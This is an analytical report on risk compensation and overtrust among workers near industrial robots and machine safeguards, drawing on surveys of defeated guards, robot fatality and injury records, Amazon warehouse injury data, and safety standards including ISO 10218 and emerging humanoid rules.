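The most relevant evidence comes from *Worker's Behavioral Adaptation to Safety Interventions and Technologies* (2020), a Virginia Tech doctoral dissertation in which participants fixed shingles to a real sloping surface in a virtual rooftop scene. They worked with no protection, with a harness that would stop a fall, and with both the harness and a guardrail. With more protection, they were less stressed, stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it, spent longer exposed to a fall and had more near misses. The effect was strongest with the guardrail, and people who liked strong sensations or tolerated risk well were more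 prone to it. According to Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave*, risk-taking rose by as much as 55%.

The dissertation concludes that risk compensation can cancel out the benefits of safety equipment. The 55% figure does not establish this, because it measures behaviour, not falls. If people spend 55% more time near the edge, any protection that cuts the chance of a fall per minute by more than 1 − 1/1.55, or about 35%, still leaves them safer than before. A sound guardrail should cut it by much more. In addition, the participants were students on an imaginary roof, who had less reason than real roofers to fear the edge.

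Risk homeostasis is a stronger version of the theory, in which people adjust their behaviour to return to a level of risk they are content with. If so, protective equipment would not make people safer in the long run unless they also came to want less risk. *Is it worth the risk* (Bier, Hafner and colleagues, 2022), a critical look at this theory, discusses its best-known example, taxi drivers who drove more riskily when their cars had anti-lock brakes. It also points out that people often judge risks by intuition. This is a problem for the theory because people can't restore a level of risk exactly if they don't know what it was. A worker who can tell from experience only that a risk is below 1% would not notice if a new sensor cut it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000.

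Some apparent evidence for compensation may have another explanation. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told people they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in laboratory tests. The helmet could not protect anyone in those tests, so people were not trading protection for a benefit. Gamble and Walker suggest that the helmet reminded people of safety without their noticing. Other researchers have failed to replicate several well-known findings of this kind, so this one deserves some caution.

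No study seems to have tested risk compensation near robots directly. The closest is an experiment by Story and colleagues, in which people kept their heads about 0.1 metres further back when a robot arm was allowed to come nearer to them. Less protection led to more care, which is risk compensation in reverse, but the effect was small. In Legler and Bullinger's experiment, adding warning lights made people much more careful. That does not contradict the theory, because warning lights make people aware of a danger, while a guardrail or a force limit reduces it.

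Compensation seems most likely with a force-limited arm, since the arm is designed to let people work close to it. Moving closer is therefore intended, but it becomes dangerous if people overtrust the robot and assume the force limit protects them from hazards it does not cover, such as a knife in the gripper or an arm swinging at face height. *Grounded Theory and Social Psychology Approach* (2022), a study of unsafe behaviour among construction workers, describes people who work more riskily because they believe superior safety devices will protect them, and so underestimate the remaining danger.

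### Who gets the minute?

At work, the person who gains from a saved minute is often not the one who bears the cost of an injury, though the calculation at the start of this section assumed the worker did both. An hourly worker earns the same whether or not they walk round the robot, and the employer gets the extra output from the saved minute. Suppose the worker receives a bonus of $0.10 for each minute saved and the employer keeps the other $0.40. An injury would cost the worker $40,000 in pain and lost earnings, and the employer $10,000 in disruption and insurance.

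| | Gain per crossing | Cost of an injury | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | $0.10 | $40,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Employer | $0.40 | $10,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Both together | $0.50 | $50,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

If the real risk is 1 in 50,000, each crossing costs the worker $0.80 on average for a gain of $0.10, while the employer gains $0.40 for an average cost of $0.20. The shortcut is a bad deal overall, especially for the worker, but the employer comes out ahead. Such an employer can get workers to cross the floor without ordering them to, just by rewarding speed and not looking too closely at how they achieve it.

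*Grounded Theory and Social Psychology Approach* distinguishes between a worker's own wishes, such as earning more, and outside pressures, such as a tight schedule. Either can outweigh safety for someone who knows the site and senses the danger, and which motive is strongest can change from moment to moment. A worker who wants extra money and one who is trying to meet a schedule may both knowingly accept a risk, but only the first clearly gains something from it.

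The difference is clearer when the worker fears dismissal. Suppose they think that each refusal to take the shortcut adds 1 in 10,000 to their chance of losing the job, which would cost them $20,000. Walking round then costs them an average of $2, plus the lost bonus. Crossing becomes the better choice for them at any risk below about 1 in 19,000, including the 1 in 50,000 that was a bad deal before. The threat changes the choice only by making the safe route more expensive. The robot is no safer, and the minute is worth no more. Crossing can therefore be entirely rational, and the worker can still have good grounds to complain about having to choose.

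A self-employed machinist's choice to step past a slow, light arm to get home a minute sooner is easier to defend. The machinist knows the equipment, keeps the time saved, bears the consequences of any injury and is free to walk around the arm instead. If nobody else is in danger, others seem to have little reason to object, although the machinist should still consider the risk of a year of crossings rather than just today's. An employee is rarely in this position. Even one who wants to take the shortcut may set an example for colleagues who don't, or may make the robot swerve or stop in a way that endangers someone else.

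Workers can also lose the benefit of crossing while still taking the risk. If most people cross, a manager who times the job may set the target by the crossing route. Workers then have to cross just to finish on time, and anyone who goes back to walking round is late.

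## Do injury records and workplace surveys show the same trade?

Outside laboratories, people do bypass protection to work faster. Safety specialists in Germany estimate that about a quarter of industrial machines have a disabled safeguard. But people often can't adjust or repair a machine while its guard is working, so disabling it isn't always a choice of speed over safety. More than half of the recorded deaths involving robots in the United States happened during this kind of work. Warehouse data show a different harm. Robots speed up the job, and people strain themselves without any contact with a robot.

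### Guards that workers switch off

The German accident insurers' study of metalworking firms is the best-known attempt to measure how often people bypass protective devices on machines. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed about a thousand safety experts and investigated about 200 machines. Three of the team, Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), report the results of 940 questionnaires in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*. On average, respondents estimated that people had permanently disabled 14% of protective devices and temporarily disabled another 23%.

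These figures are experts' impressions, not counts. In a statement, DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, applies the combined 37% to stationary industrial machines instead of protective devices. The percentages for machines and devices could differ a good deal, because one machine may have several guards.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey from 2020 to 2022 in which 839 people, mostly safety professionals, gave estimates for all kinds of industry. On average, they estimated that people had permanently defeated safeguards on 10% of machines and temporarily defeated them on another 17.2%. In wood and metalworking, the two figures totalled 39.6%. That sector is broader than the one in the 2006 study, but there is no sign of a fall. Even so, 57.3% of respondents believed the practice had become less common over ten years.

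Respondents said people most often defeat safeguards when troubleshooting (63.3%), followed by setting up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). Someone looking for a fault may need to watch the machine move, which a closed guard can prevent. Lüken and colleagues found that some machines had operating modes that nobody could use without tampering. A worker at such a machine can disable the guard or leave the job undone. Disabling it is the "situational" rule-breaking that safety guidance describes, and is weak evidence of how much danger the worker would accept to save time.

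Lüken and colleagues also list a faster pace of work among the rewards for tampering, and note that the person responsible often suffers no penalty. The newer survey suggests that people are less likely to defeat a safeguard that doesn't get in their way. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as a gate that stops the machine when it opens, while 14.9% said the same of devices such as light barriers, which DGUV describes as less of a hindrance. Light barriers may also be harder to defeat, which could explain part of the difference.

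The 2006 study is unusual because it asked inspectors and machine operators how much danger they thought tampering had created. On a scale from 1 to 6, the operators rated the danger significantly lower than the inspectors did. If the inspectors were right, many operators underestimated the danger. But operators have a reason to play down the danger when an inspector has just caught them with a disabled guard, and inspectors may exaggerate it because they see the accidents. There was no measured accident rate to check either group's ratings against.

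Permanently disabling a guard can also lead other workers to overtrust the machine. The worker who jams a gate switch accepts the risk knowing that opening the gate no longer stops the machine, but a colleague on the next shift may open it and walk in, expecting the machine to stop as it always has.

### What supervisors knew

Half of the respondents in the newer survey (50.7%) knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated safeguard. Only 16.9% could definitely rule this out. DGUV compared companies where managers tolerated the practice, at least sometimes, with companies where they did not:

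| | Tolerated | Not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a defeated safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanently defeated safeguard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Respondents reporting an accident from defeating | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV attributes the difference to managers' influence. This is plausible, since a worker has less to lose by disabling a guard if the manager tolerates it. But the comparison may exaggerate the effect. Some respondents oversee safety in several companies, which makes them more likely to have come across both a tolerant manager and an accident. Managers may also tolerate tampering because they have bought machines that are hard to run without it.

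Workers may learn to defeat safeguards from the manufacturer's staff. In the survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat one, most often while installing or testing a machine, and some said fitters had explained how to do it.

EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the same survey, puts the resulting injuries at about 10,000 a year. None of these figures is specific to robots. They cover the kinds of gates, fences and light barriers that surround many industrial robots, but people might bypass these safeguards more or less often with a robot than with a lathe.

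### Deaths and injuries involving robots

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in 26 years by searching the official census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then reading the descriptions. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the deaths, and in 32 cases a robot moving under its own power made direct contact with the person.

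At least 24 people died during maintenance on the robot. The descriptions specify the kind of maintenance in 17 cases, and 12 of these were unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. German workers defeat guards most often for these jobs, which suggests that the two kinds of evidence are about the same problem.

The death records don't establish how often the person who died had bypassed a safeguard. The descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or safety curtain in ten of the 41 cases, but the person could have climbed a fence, walked through an open gate or been inside with permission. The other 31 descriptions may have left out a cage that was there. Layne therefore treats such figures as lower limits. Mentions of maintenance rose from 42% of deaths in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, perhaps only because officials were writing longer descriptions.

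The figures also lack hours of exposure. Suppose maintenance made up 5% of the time people spent near robots, and that the 17 deaths without a mention of it really happened during other work. An hour of maintenance would then be about 27 times as deadly as an hour of anything else:

(24 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (17 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 27

If maintenance made up half the time, it would be only 1.4 times as deadly. Nobody recorded which is closer to the truth.

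Less serious injuries are more common, and the records of them have similar gaps. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 robot accidents in severe-injury reports made to the US workplace safety regulator between 2015 and 2022. They call for guards and sensors that can detect individual limbs, and for measures that prevent finger amputations after contact. A system designed to detect a whole person may miss a hand, and a worker who has seen it stop for people could easily expect it to stop for fingers too. That would be overtrust, but the researchers used short accident reports and did not ask workers what they had expected.

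The largest set of records comes from Ohio. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. They classified 58% as contact with objects or equipment and 21% as overexertion, such as straining a back while loading parts for a robot. Contact can mean that a person bumped into a stationary robot as well as that a moving robot hit someone.

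The robot was caged in 14% of the Ohio claims and uncaged in 31%. In the other 55%, the researchers couldn't tell. They describe three quarters of the claims as involving collaborative robot arms in a shared workspace, but they counted applications such as welding and handling materials as collaborative, and some of the claims are more than a decade older than the 2012 and 2016 safety standards they associate with such arms. The figure probably shows that most of the injured people were working with a robot in some way, not that modern collaborative arms hurt most of them.

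An Ohio worker reached under a driverless vehicle for its safety switch, and a wheel ran over the worker's hand. The worker was trying to use the safety equipment, and the position of the switch may have been the problem. A record like this could still look like carelessness around a robot.

Temporary workers made at least 114 of the claims, mostly while working in factories. Suresh and colleagues point out that such workers often lack safety training and don't know the workplace. Newcomers may misjudge a robot because they have never seen what it can do, so growing too used to robots may not explain every injury. But we can't say which group is at greater risk without knowing how many hours each group worked.

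### A death in a die-casting cell

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) began investigating robot deaths with a case in Michigan in 1984. A die-cast operator entered the working area of a robot that served a casting machine. According to OSHA's *Robotics*, he went in to do maintenance, and the back of the robot pinned him against a steel safety pole. Layne adds that the operator had not shut off the power or locked it out (secured the switch so the machine can't restart).

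The operator's decision to leave the power on is the most visible cause, but it would not have killed him by itself. His entry did not stop the robot, so either the way he got in had no working interlock or he had bypassed it. The pole gave the robot something to crush him against. The back of the machine was a less obvious hazard than the arm, so someone who kept clear of the arm might have thought he was safe.

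He had a reason to leave the power on, because an automated casting system makes nothing while it is locked out. But there is no deadline or impatient supervisor in the published summaries. He may have known the danger and wanted to keep the castings coming, or thought that the robot would not move toward him. Perhaps he had done the same job safely so often that he no longer thought about the power. An interlocked gate could have saved him whichever explanation is right, but we can learn little from this accident about which of these mistakes people make most often.

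Even the physical facts of an accident can be hard to establish. Claims Journal's *NIOSH* (2019) describes a worker who died in 2001 after putting his head beneath a robot to inspect an injection moulding machine. Layne appears to describe the same death, but says the worker was on top of the robot, looking for tools he had recently used. A worker retrieving tools he had left behind may have been more tempted to hurry than one inspecting the machine as part of his job.

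A later case hints more strongly at a false belief. A worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed the worker. People may assume a stationary robot is switched off, especially if it gives no sign that it is waiting to resume. But here too the worker died, so investigators could not ask what the worker had expected.

CDC's article on NIOSH investigations, *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations*, notes that injury databases lack standard codes for robots and detailed accounts of how incidents happened. They also leave out near misses. If a hundred people reach past a robot arm and it stops for 99 of them, at most one will appear in an injury record. In the German survey, 27.1% of respondents knew of a near accident from a defeated safeguard, but not how many there had been. Some employers have better information. Amazon runs a reporting system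 for hazards, near misses and safety suggestions, and says it acted on more than 200,000 reports in 2023.

### Do robots make work safer overall?

People can take risks around robots and still be safer than they were without the robots. A robot that lifts heavy castings removes many chances for workers to injure their backs, even if it adds a small chance of a crushed hand. Injury records that include only robot accidents don't show this benefit, because prevented injuries don't lead to claims.

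The benefit is probably real. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020, and those involving more than a week off work fell by 61%. In the United States, robot-related deaths stayed below two a year while annual robot installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. Unless American factories had little share in that growth, deaths per robot probably fell. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards helped in Ohio, but they had no reliable employee counts to calculate rates. Fewer people may also have been doing the riskiest jobs by 2020.

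European evidence on how hard people work beside robots is also fairly encouraging. Suresh and colleagues cite a German study by Gihleb and colleagues (2022) that linked exposure to industrial robots with a 4% fall in the physical intensity of jobs and a 5% fall in disability. The study covers industrial robots in general, so the results may differ for people who share a bench with a collaborative arm. Lower physical intensity also doesn't necessarily mean a slower pace, because a worker who no longer lifts anything heavy may have to make many more small movements an hour.

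Suresh and colleagues cite other research that found injuries in developing countries became more frequent in the first years after robots arrived, then declined as safety regulation caught up. A short study could therefore end before the decline.

### Faster work without a collision

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood, 2023) compares injury records from 2016 to 2020 at 141 Amazon warehouses, some with robots and some without. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries, defined as those that made people miss work, but 77% more injuries that did not.

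George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025), an account of the same research, gives broken bones and bad falls as examples of severe injuries, and sprains and repetitive strain as examples of non-severe ones. Severe injuries fell because robots took over much of the lifting and walking. Non-severe injuries rose partly because the remaining jobs became faster and more repetitive. This rise was especially sharp in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, when pressure to work fast is presumably highest.

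Whether robots raised the total number of injuries depends on the ratio of severe to lesser injuries beforehand. A warehouse with 100 of each would go from 200 injuries to 237, while one with 100 severe and 40 lesser injuries would go from 140 to about 131. The total rises if the warehouse started with more than about 52 lesser injuries for every 100 severe ones. A total also gives a sprained wrist the same weight as a broken leg.

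Journalists seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. Engadget reports that an investigation by the news organisation Reveal found serious injury rates were 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses between 2016 and 2019. The definition of "serious" could explain much of the conflict. In the letter that opened a US Senate investigation, reproduced in the Senate HELP Committee's *Appendix C*, serious injuries include those that put people on modified duties as well as those that kept them at home. If Reveal counted injuries the same way, many of its serious ones would be the kind that Ravindran and colleagues found to be rising. Amazon has said that its overall and lost-time injury rates were lower at robotic sites in 2022, after the period covered by either study.

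The pace was higher at robotic sites. Reveal found that workers in traditional warehouses were expected to handle about 100 items an hour, while those in robotic ones had targets of up to 400, according to Carrier Management (2020). In online posts that Ravindran and colleagues analysed, some workers described targets two to three times as high. The work was not necessarily harder in proportion, because robots brought the shelves to people who would otherwise have had to walk. Some workers called the robotic job "not physically exhausting", though others described burning out or "zoning out". Workers still have to reach for every item, and that repetition can strain a wrist or shoulder even if each movement is easy.

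Most of this harm does not involve workers trading safety for time. A picker who develops a sore shoulder may never have broken a rule, entered a robot's path or misjudged what a robot would do. The injury builds up over thousands of ordinary movements at a speed someone else sets. The warehouse comparison is therefore good evidence that the pace of working with robots can hurt people, but it provides almost no evidence about trust in robots.

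### The dispute over quotas

There is some evidence that warehouse workers also skip safety steps to save time. For *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), majority staff of the US Senate committee responsible for labour (HELP) interviewed 135 people, most of them current or former Amazon workers. Workers said they could not meet their hourly targets if they used ladders properly or waited for a colleague to help with a heavy load. A colleague who helped could also lose credit for the time away from their own task.

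One woman asked for help with a 90-pound item that had caught in a conveyor belt. She says she was told that the warehouse did not do team lifts and that she should hurry because she was behind her quota. She lifted it alone and suffered three bulging discs and four dislocated ribs. No robot was involved, but the case shows the influence of production demands more clearly than the Michigan death does. Overtrust is a poor explanation, because she had recognised the danger and tried to avoid it. Calling the lift her choice would also ignore the pressure she described.

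Other workers may have chosen less deliberately. One had a clock at his workstation that counted the seconds between items, and he found it almost impossible to keep thinking about safe posture while the number went up. Like the hurried pedestrians who hardly looked at the traffic, he had less attention left for his own safety.

Amazon objects that 135 people are a tiny part of a US workforce of more than 800,000, and that it can't check anonymous stories. The first point is a good reason not to use the interviews to estimate how often workers skip safety steps, especially since the people who came forward probably had more complaints than most. But it doesn't show that their accounts are false. Amazon also says it bases its expectations on what each site's staff achieve. Most people can therefore meet the targets, but not necessarily safely, because staff may already be taking shortcuts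 to reach the rates on which the targets are based.

Amazon's main argument that speed doesn't cause injuries is that its deliveries became faster between 2019 and 2023 while its recordable injury rate fell by 28% and its lost-time injury rate by 75%. However, the company attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers and cutting steps from the process, not to pushing people harder. If so, delivery speed is a poor measure of how fast each person works, and the figures can't show what happens when a worker has to speed up.

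An internal Amazon project called Soteria came closer to testing this. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the company stopped disciplining people for missing speed targets and gave them more time off. According to the Senate HELP Committee, the project's staff found that both policies reduced the risk of injury, but senior leaders declined to make them permanent, partly out of concern for productivity. Amazon replies that its economists found the analysis flawed. A second internal team had suggested that some workers were frailer than others. Frailty could explain why some workers get hurt more than others at the same pace, but it is a weaker explanation for why injuries fell after the policies changed, unless the extra time off let the frailest workers stay home. The pandemic also changed much else in warehouses, so settling the question would require a trial of the same policies in ordinary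 times.

Amazon also points to a Washington state judge who heard six weeks of evidence, including criticism of Soteria, and threw out the state's citations against the company. The judge ruled that the regulator had not established that the pace of work was hazardous, and the decision survived an appeal. The ruling is a reason not to treat the danger as proven, but it doesn't show that the pace was safe.

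A second project, Elderwand, produced a limit on how many times per shift a worker could repeat a picking task before the risk of back injury rose. The committee says that Amazon refused to enforce the limit after testing how it would affect customers. Amazon says the project was a trial of forced breaks that were ineffective. Both could be right, since limiting repetitions might reduce injuries even if forced breaks didn't.

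## What reduces overtrust and risky shortcuts?

Amazon's internal projects tried to reduce injuries by changing what the company demanded of its workers. Other remedies correct what people believe about a robot, or make the robot keep clear of people regardless of their beliefs. Each remedy helps only some of the people who take risks. Correcting a false belief, for example, doesn't help someone who knows the danger but is in a hurry.

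### Showing what the robot will do

Researchers at Bowling Green State University and New York University built an app that shows a mobile robot's plans on an ordinary Android phone. The phone's camera view can show a pin at the robot's destination, the route it will take, or a virtual copy of the robot driving with a buffer zone around it. According to NYU Tandon, 58 people watched scenarios in the app and scored an average of 86.5% on questions about where the robot was going, what was in its way and which areas would stay safe to stand in.

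The university describes this as a significant improvement in people's understanding, but mentions no group that answered without the display. The score shows that people can read the display, but not how much they would have understood from watching the robot alone. More than 96% said the app made them more confident in predicting what the robot would do. That confidence could be a problem when their predictions are wrong, because people who are unsure where the robot will go have more reason to keep back.

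Chang and colleagues also recommend live visual information, although one participant complained that the coloured grid in their display hid the drone, which made him feel less safe. Knowing more about a robot's plans may also encourage people to overrule the display. Someone who can see that the drone is heading for the far corner might reasonably cross a red square near the table. But this is safe only if the drone keeps to its plan, so a display that people will treat as advice should also show where the robot could go if it changed course.

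### Warnings, briefings and practice failures

Chang and colleagues also recommend warning people when they stray from the permitted path, briefing them beforehand on the robot's abilities and limitations, and training them in what to do when they are unsure. They did not test any of these three measures. They add that the system must support what the training teaches, since telling people to ask for a new path doesn't help if the system doesn't respond to the request.

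A warning would help people who stray by accident, but all five people who crossed the forbidden floor in the drone experiment knew they were leaving the path. Repeating the rule ("return to the blue squares") would have given them no new information. Warning them of the danger ("the drone is coming this way") might have worked better.

Warnings also become less effective if most of them are false alarms. Suppose workers stray into a robot's area 10,000 times, and the robot is approaching in ten of those cases. If an alarm sounds every time, only one alarm in a thousand signals real danger. If it sounds only when the system predicts that the robot is coming, and is wrong about 1% of the harmless crossings, about one alarm in eleven is real. Workers have much more reason to heed the second alarm. Nearly everyone heeded the orange lights in Legler and Bullinger's experiment, but those lights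 had the advantage of coming on when the arm really was malfunctioning.

Briefings can fail by being too general. Most workers already know that sensors sometimes fail, and research found that instructions did not prevent automation bias. A specific warning such as "The scanner can't detect anything below your knees" is more useful than "Stay alert" because workers then know when not to rely on the scanner.

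Trainers can also make an arm malfunction at low speed or in virtual reality, so that trainees can safely practise recognising the fault and stepping away. The choice of failure matters because experience with one kind may not carry over to another. The Georgia Tech volunteers followed a robot that had already got lost, perhaps because they saw finding an exit as a different skill. Practice with a dropped part may likewise do little to prepare someone for an arm that fails to stop.

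The failure rate in training can also mislead people. An arm that fails twice in 20 practice cycles, but once in 10,000 at work, will seem far less reliable than it is. Trainers can tell people the true rate, but a long run without faults may make them complacent again, so trainers would probably need to repeat the practice.

Wagner, who helped run the Georgia Tech experiment, wants robots themselves to correct people's excessive trust. Penn State's *No Time to Explain* describes his project, which has $500,000 from the US National Science Foundation and runs from June 2021 to May 2027. It aims to find out what leads people to trust a robot too much in an evacuation, and to build robots that can recognise this as it happens and correct it with commands and explanations.

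To discourage overtrust, a robot has to detect when it shouldn't be trusted, which is difficult. If the robot that pointed to a dark, blocked room had detected that the room was not an exit, it could have pointed somewhere else. Discouraging trust makes more sense when a robot can detect its own uncertainty but has no better answer, for instance because smoke has blocked its camera's view. The project also plans to give robots ways to assert authority, which could help when their directions are right but would make overtrust worse when they are wrong.

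### Making the safe way quicker

Shorter waits make shortcuts less worthwhile. In the earlier example, crossing to save a minute was worthwhile on average only if the risk was below 1 in 100,000. If crossing saved only ten seconds, the risk would have to be below 1 in 600,000. Employers can also make the saved time less valuable by dropping a speed bonus or a penalty for missing a target.

A visible countdown shows people that the wait will end and that the system is still working. But it might also tempt some of them to cross. Someone who would have stayed put, expecting the path to reappear at any moment, may see "55 seconds" and decide that it is too long. A warehouse could test this by switching the countdown on and off on random days and comparing how many people cross.

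Alternatively, the robot can give way. Stopping it whenever someone enters its area is simple, but each stop delays production, which may tempt people to disable the sensor. Pereira, Baumann and colleagues, in *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, tested a robot that slows instead. Before each small movement, the robot calculates everywhere a nearby person could reach by the time it has moved and stopped. It makes the movement only if it could not collide with the person while moving or stopping. Otherwise it brakes along its planned path, using a stop it has already checked.

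In the experiment, 28 people assembled a children's jigsaw puzzle, fetching the pieces one at a time from the base of a small moving arm. The arm slowed as necessary for 15 of them and stopped whenever the other 13 crossed a fixed boundary. Everyone did four runs on each of three days.

The fixed boundary needed a margin of 37 centimetres, calculated by multiplying a person's maximum speed by the time the system took to react and stop:

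2.0 m/s × 0.186 s = 0.372 m

Slow sensors make this margin grow quickly. With a camera that took 0.3 seconds longer to detect people, it would be 97 centimetres.

| | Slowing robot (15 people) | Stopping robot (13 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Time the robot lost per run (median) | 36.2 s | 56.6 s |
| Time the person took per run (median) | 137.4 s | 128.5 s |
| Needed more time to adapt to the robot | 6 | 1 |
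| Found it annoying when the robot waited | 1 | 1 |

The slowing robot lost 36% less time, and this advantage lasted through all three days. People's times did not differ significantly between the groups, and those with the slowing robot were, if anything, a little slower. In a factory, the employer would therefore get most of the benefit, unless the worker's target depended on the robot's output.

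The trial by Pereira and colleagues shows that people can be protected with much less lost production time, which gives employers and workers less reason to switch the protection off. It did not test whether slowing the robot prevents shortcuts, because both groups were free to walk up to the robot whenever they needed a piece and so had no rule to break.

Both groups felt safer after 12 runs than after one. There was no significant difference between the groups at first, but by the end, people with the stopping robot felt safer than those with the slowing robot. Pereira and colleagues suggest this is because the stopping robot halted earlier and further away. They also think people may need longer to get used to a robot that slows. That would fit the number who said they needed more time, but with groups this small, that difference may be due to chance.

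People who feel safer may stop checking, so feeling safer is not always an improvement. One participant listened for the noisy motors instead of looking at the arm, which would not work for someone wearing ear defenders. Another believed the robot was learning to adapt to them and was surprised to hear that it wasn't. Experience had not corrected that belief, but a brief explanation on the first day could have.

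### What the 2025 standard requires

A robot that stops when it detects a person protects both overconfident and hurried workers, provided its sensors work and it is set up properly. ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, is largely about ensuring this. The 2025 revision has one part for robot manufacturers and another for whoever integrates the robot into a workplace.

Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, explains that manufacturers must now provide more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few under the 2011 edition. These are control-system features that people's safety depends on, such as a speed limit. Nelson Shea works for the robot maker Universal Robots and has chaired the international committee on these standards, so she knows the document well but is not a neutral judge of it. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety* lists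 other changes, including two classes of robot with different safety requirements and a maximum-force test for Class I robots.

The second part requires the builder to assess the risks and protect people from them. The builder doesn't have to use a fence, and may instead use scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions. ISO (2025) sets requirements for robots that keep their distance and for robots that limit the force of contact. The annex on calculating the distance is mandatory, while the one on contact limits is guidance. Other sections cover unexpected start-up, people trapped inside the protected area, and maintenance, during which many of the recorded deaths involving robots happened.

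The standard also covers the instructions that come with a robot cell, including what to do in abnormal situations. Nelson Shea points out that companies that assemble their own cells must meet the same requirements as specialist firms. She expects the 2011 edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027 and says manufacturers need to comply with the new one by then. However, ISO standards are voluntary in themselves, and a worker can still tape over a sensor in a cell that complies with them.

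### Humanoids without fences

Unlike a fixed arm, a two-legged robot can fall over when the power goes off, so an emergency stop that makes an arm safe could drop a humanoid on the person who pressed the button. A robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone well over a metre away just by falling, so a safe distance has to allow for its height as well as its stopping distance.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (Wen, 2026) collects 126 hazardous events involving humanoid robots and people. The most common kind, at 14.3%, was the robot falling onto a person. Half of the events came from online videos and the rest from research papers and company reports, so this figure is not an accident rate. In about 73% of the events, at least two warning signs, such as a slipping foot and a twisting torso, overlapped within roughly a second, which leaves a bystander little time to notice them and move. Wen proposes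 a robot that monitors such signs and becomes more cautious as they build up, but demonstrated it only in a simulation.

Existing industrial standards do not fill this gap. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around, and that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance. The part of ISO 10218 for manufacturers also excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach.

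ISO is developing a standard for balancing robots. By June 2026, it had a committee draft of the first part, which covers only the robot itself and only workplaces closed to the public. A second part will cover deploying these robots. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that helps draft the standard, gives a start date of July 2025 and a three-year timeline, which would mean publication in about mid-2028.

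China is planning standards for humanoid robots, but they are not finished. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan to write them by 2028. Zhou and Zhang's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the industry ministry also sought comments on plans for mandatory standards on mechanical and electrical safety. A planned standard on ethical design would require humanoids to keep reminding users that they are robots, and would forbid them to encourage emotional dependence. These rules are mainly for robots in homes and care, but they might also make people less likely to assume that a machine has human judgement.

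In September 2026, the American company Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid that it says can work near people without the barriers its earlier models needed. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot is meant to detect people nearby using sensors and software, then stop or sit down to avoid a collision. It also uses lights and sounds to warn people when it is about to move. Sitting down is a sensible way to address the risk of falling, if the robot has time to do it. The same article warns that humanoids with legs are less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels.

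In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, the humanoid maker Agility calls working safely near people a hard problem and adds, "we have solved it". Its record so far can't establish that. Its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours in customers' facilities. Even if nobody got hurt in that time, the 3/n rule would exclude only injury rates above about 1 in 22,000 hours. At that rate, a warehouse with 150 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would have about 14 injuries a year. Those hours are also weak evidence of how safe Digit 5 will be without barriers, because the earlier models worked behind them.

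Demonstrations are even weaker evidence. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, argues that they show what a robot can do in ideal conditions but not how it handles rare and confusing ones. Daniele Pucci, who runs the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, similarly distinguishes between a machine that is clever on average and one that is safe in the worst case, in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026). Someone who watches a humanoid sort parts skilfully all morning has seen only that it is clever on average, but may easily assume that it is also safe in the worst case. Research could help to distinguish the two, but Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, found that relatively few of 121 recent studies dealt with standards, and that work on standards lagged behind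 the technology.

### Who should keep the distance?

Current practice makes the robot responsible for keeping clear of people. Some researchers would rather give most of this responsibility to the worker, as long as the worker can see where the robot is and where it is going. They argue that robots waste time by repeatedly slowing and stopping, and that people don't fully trust the sensors. The worker and the robot may end up monitoring each other, and some workers may stay further away than necessary to avoid slowing the robot.

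In a trial of this idea, 16 people wearing augmented-reality headsets brought sheets of paper to a robot arm for inspection. Their view turned yellow when they came within the arm's reach, orange when they entered the area it was moving through, and red when they were very close to it. Sounds also indicated how near the danger was. The arm stopped if a person entered the red zone but did not otherwise slow down.

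Each participant did the task three times, taking about 60 seconds and spending 11 of them in the orange zone. People entered the red zone in six of the 48 runs. Otherwise they stayed at least 60 centimetres from the arm. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they felt safe.

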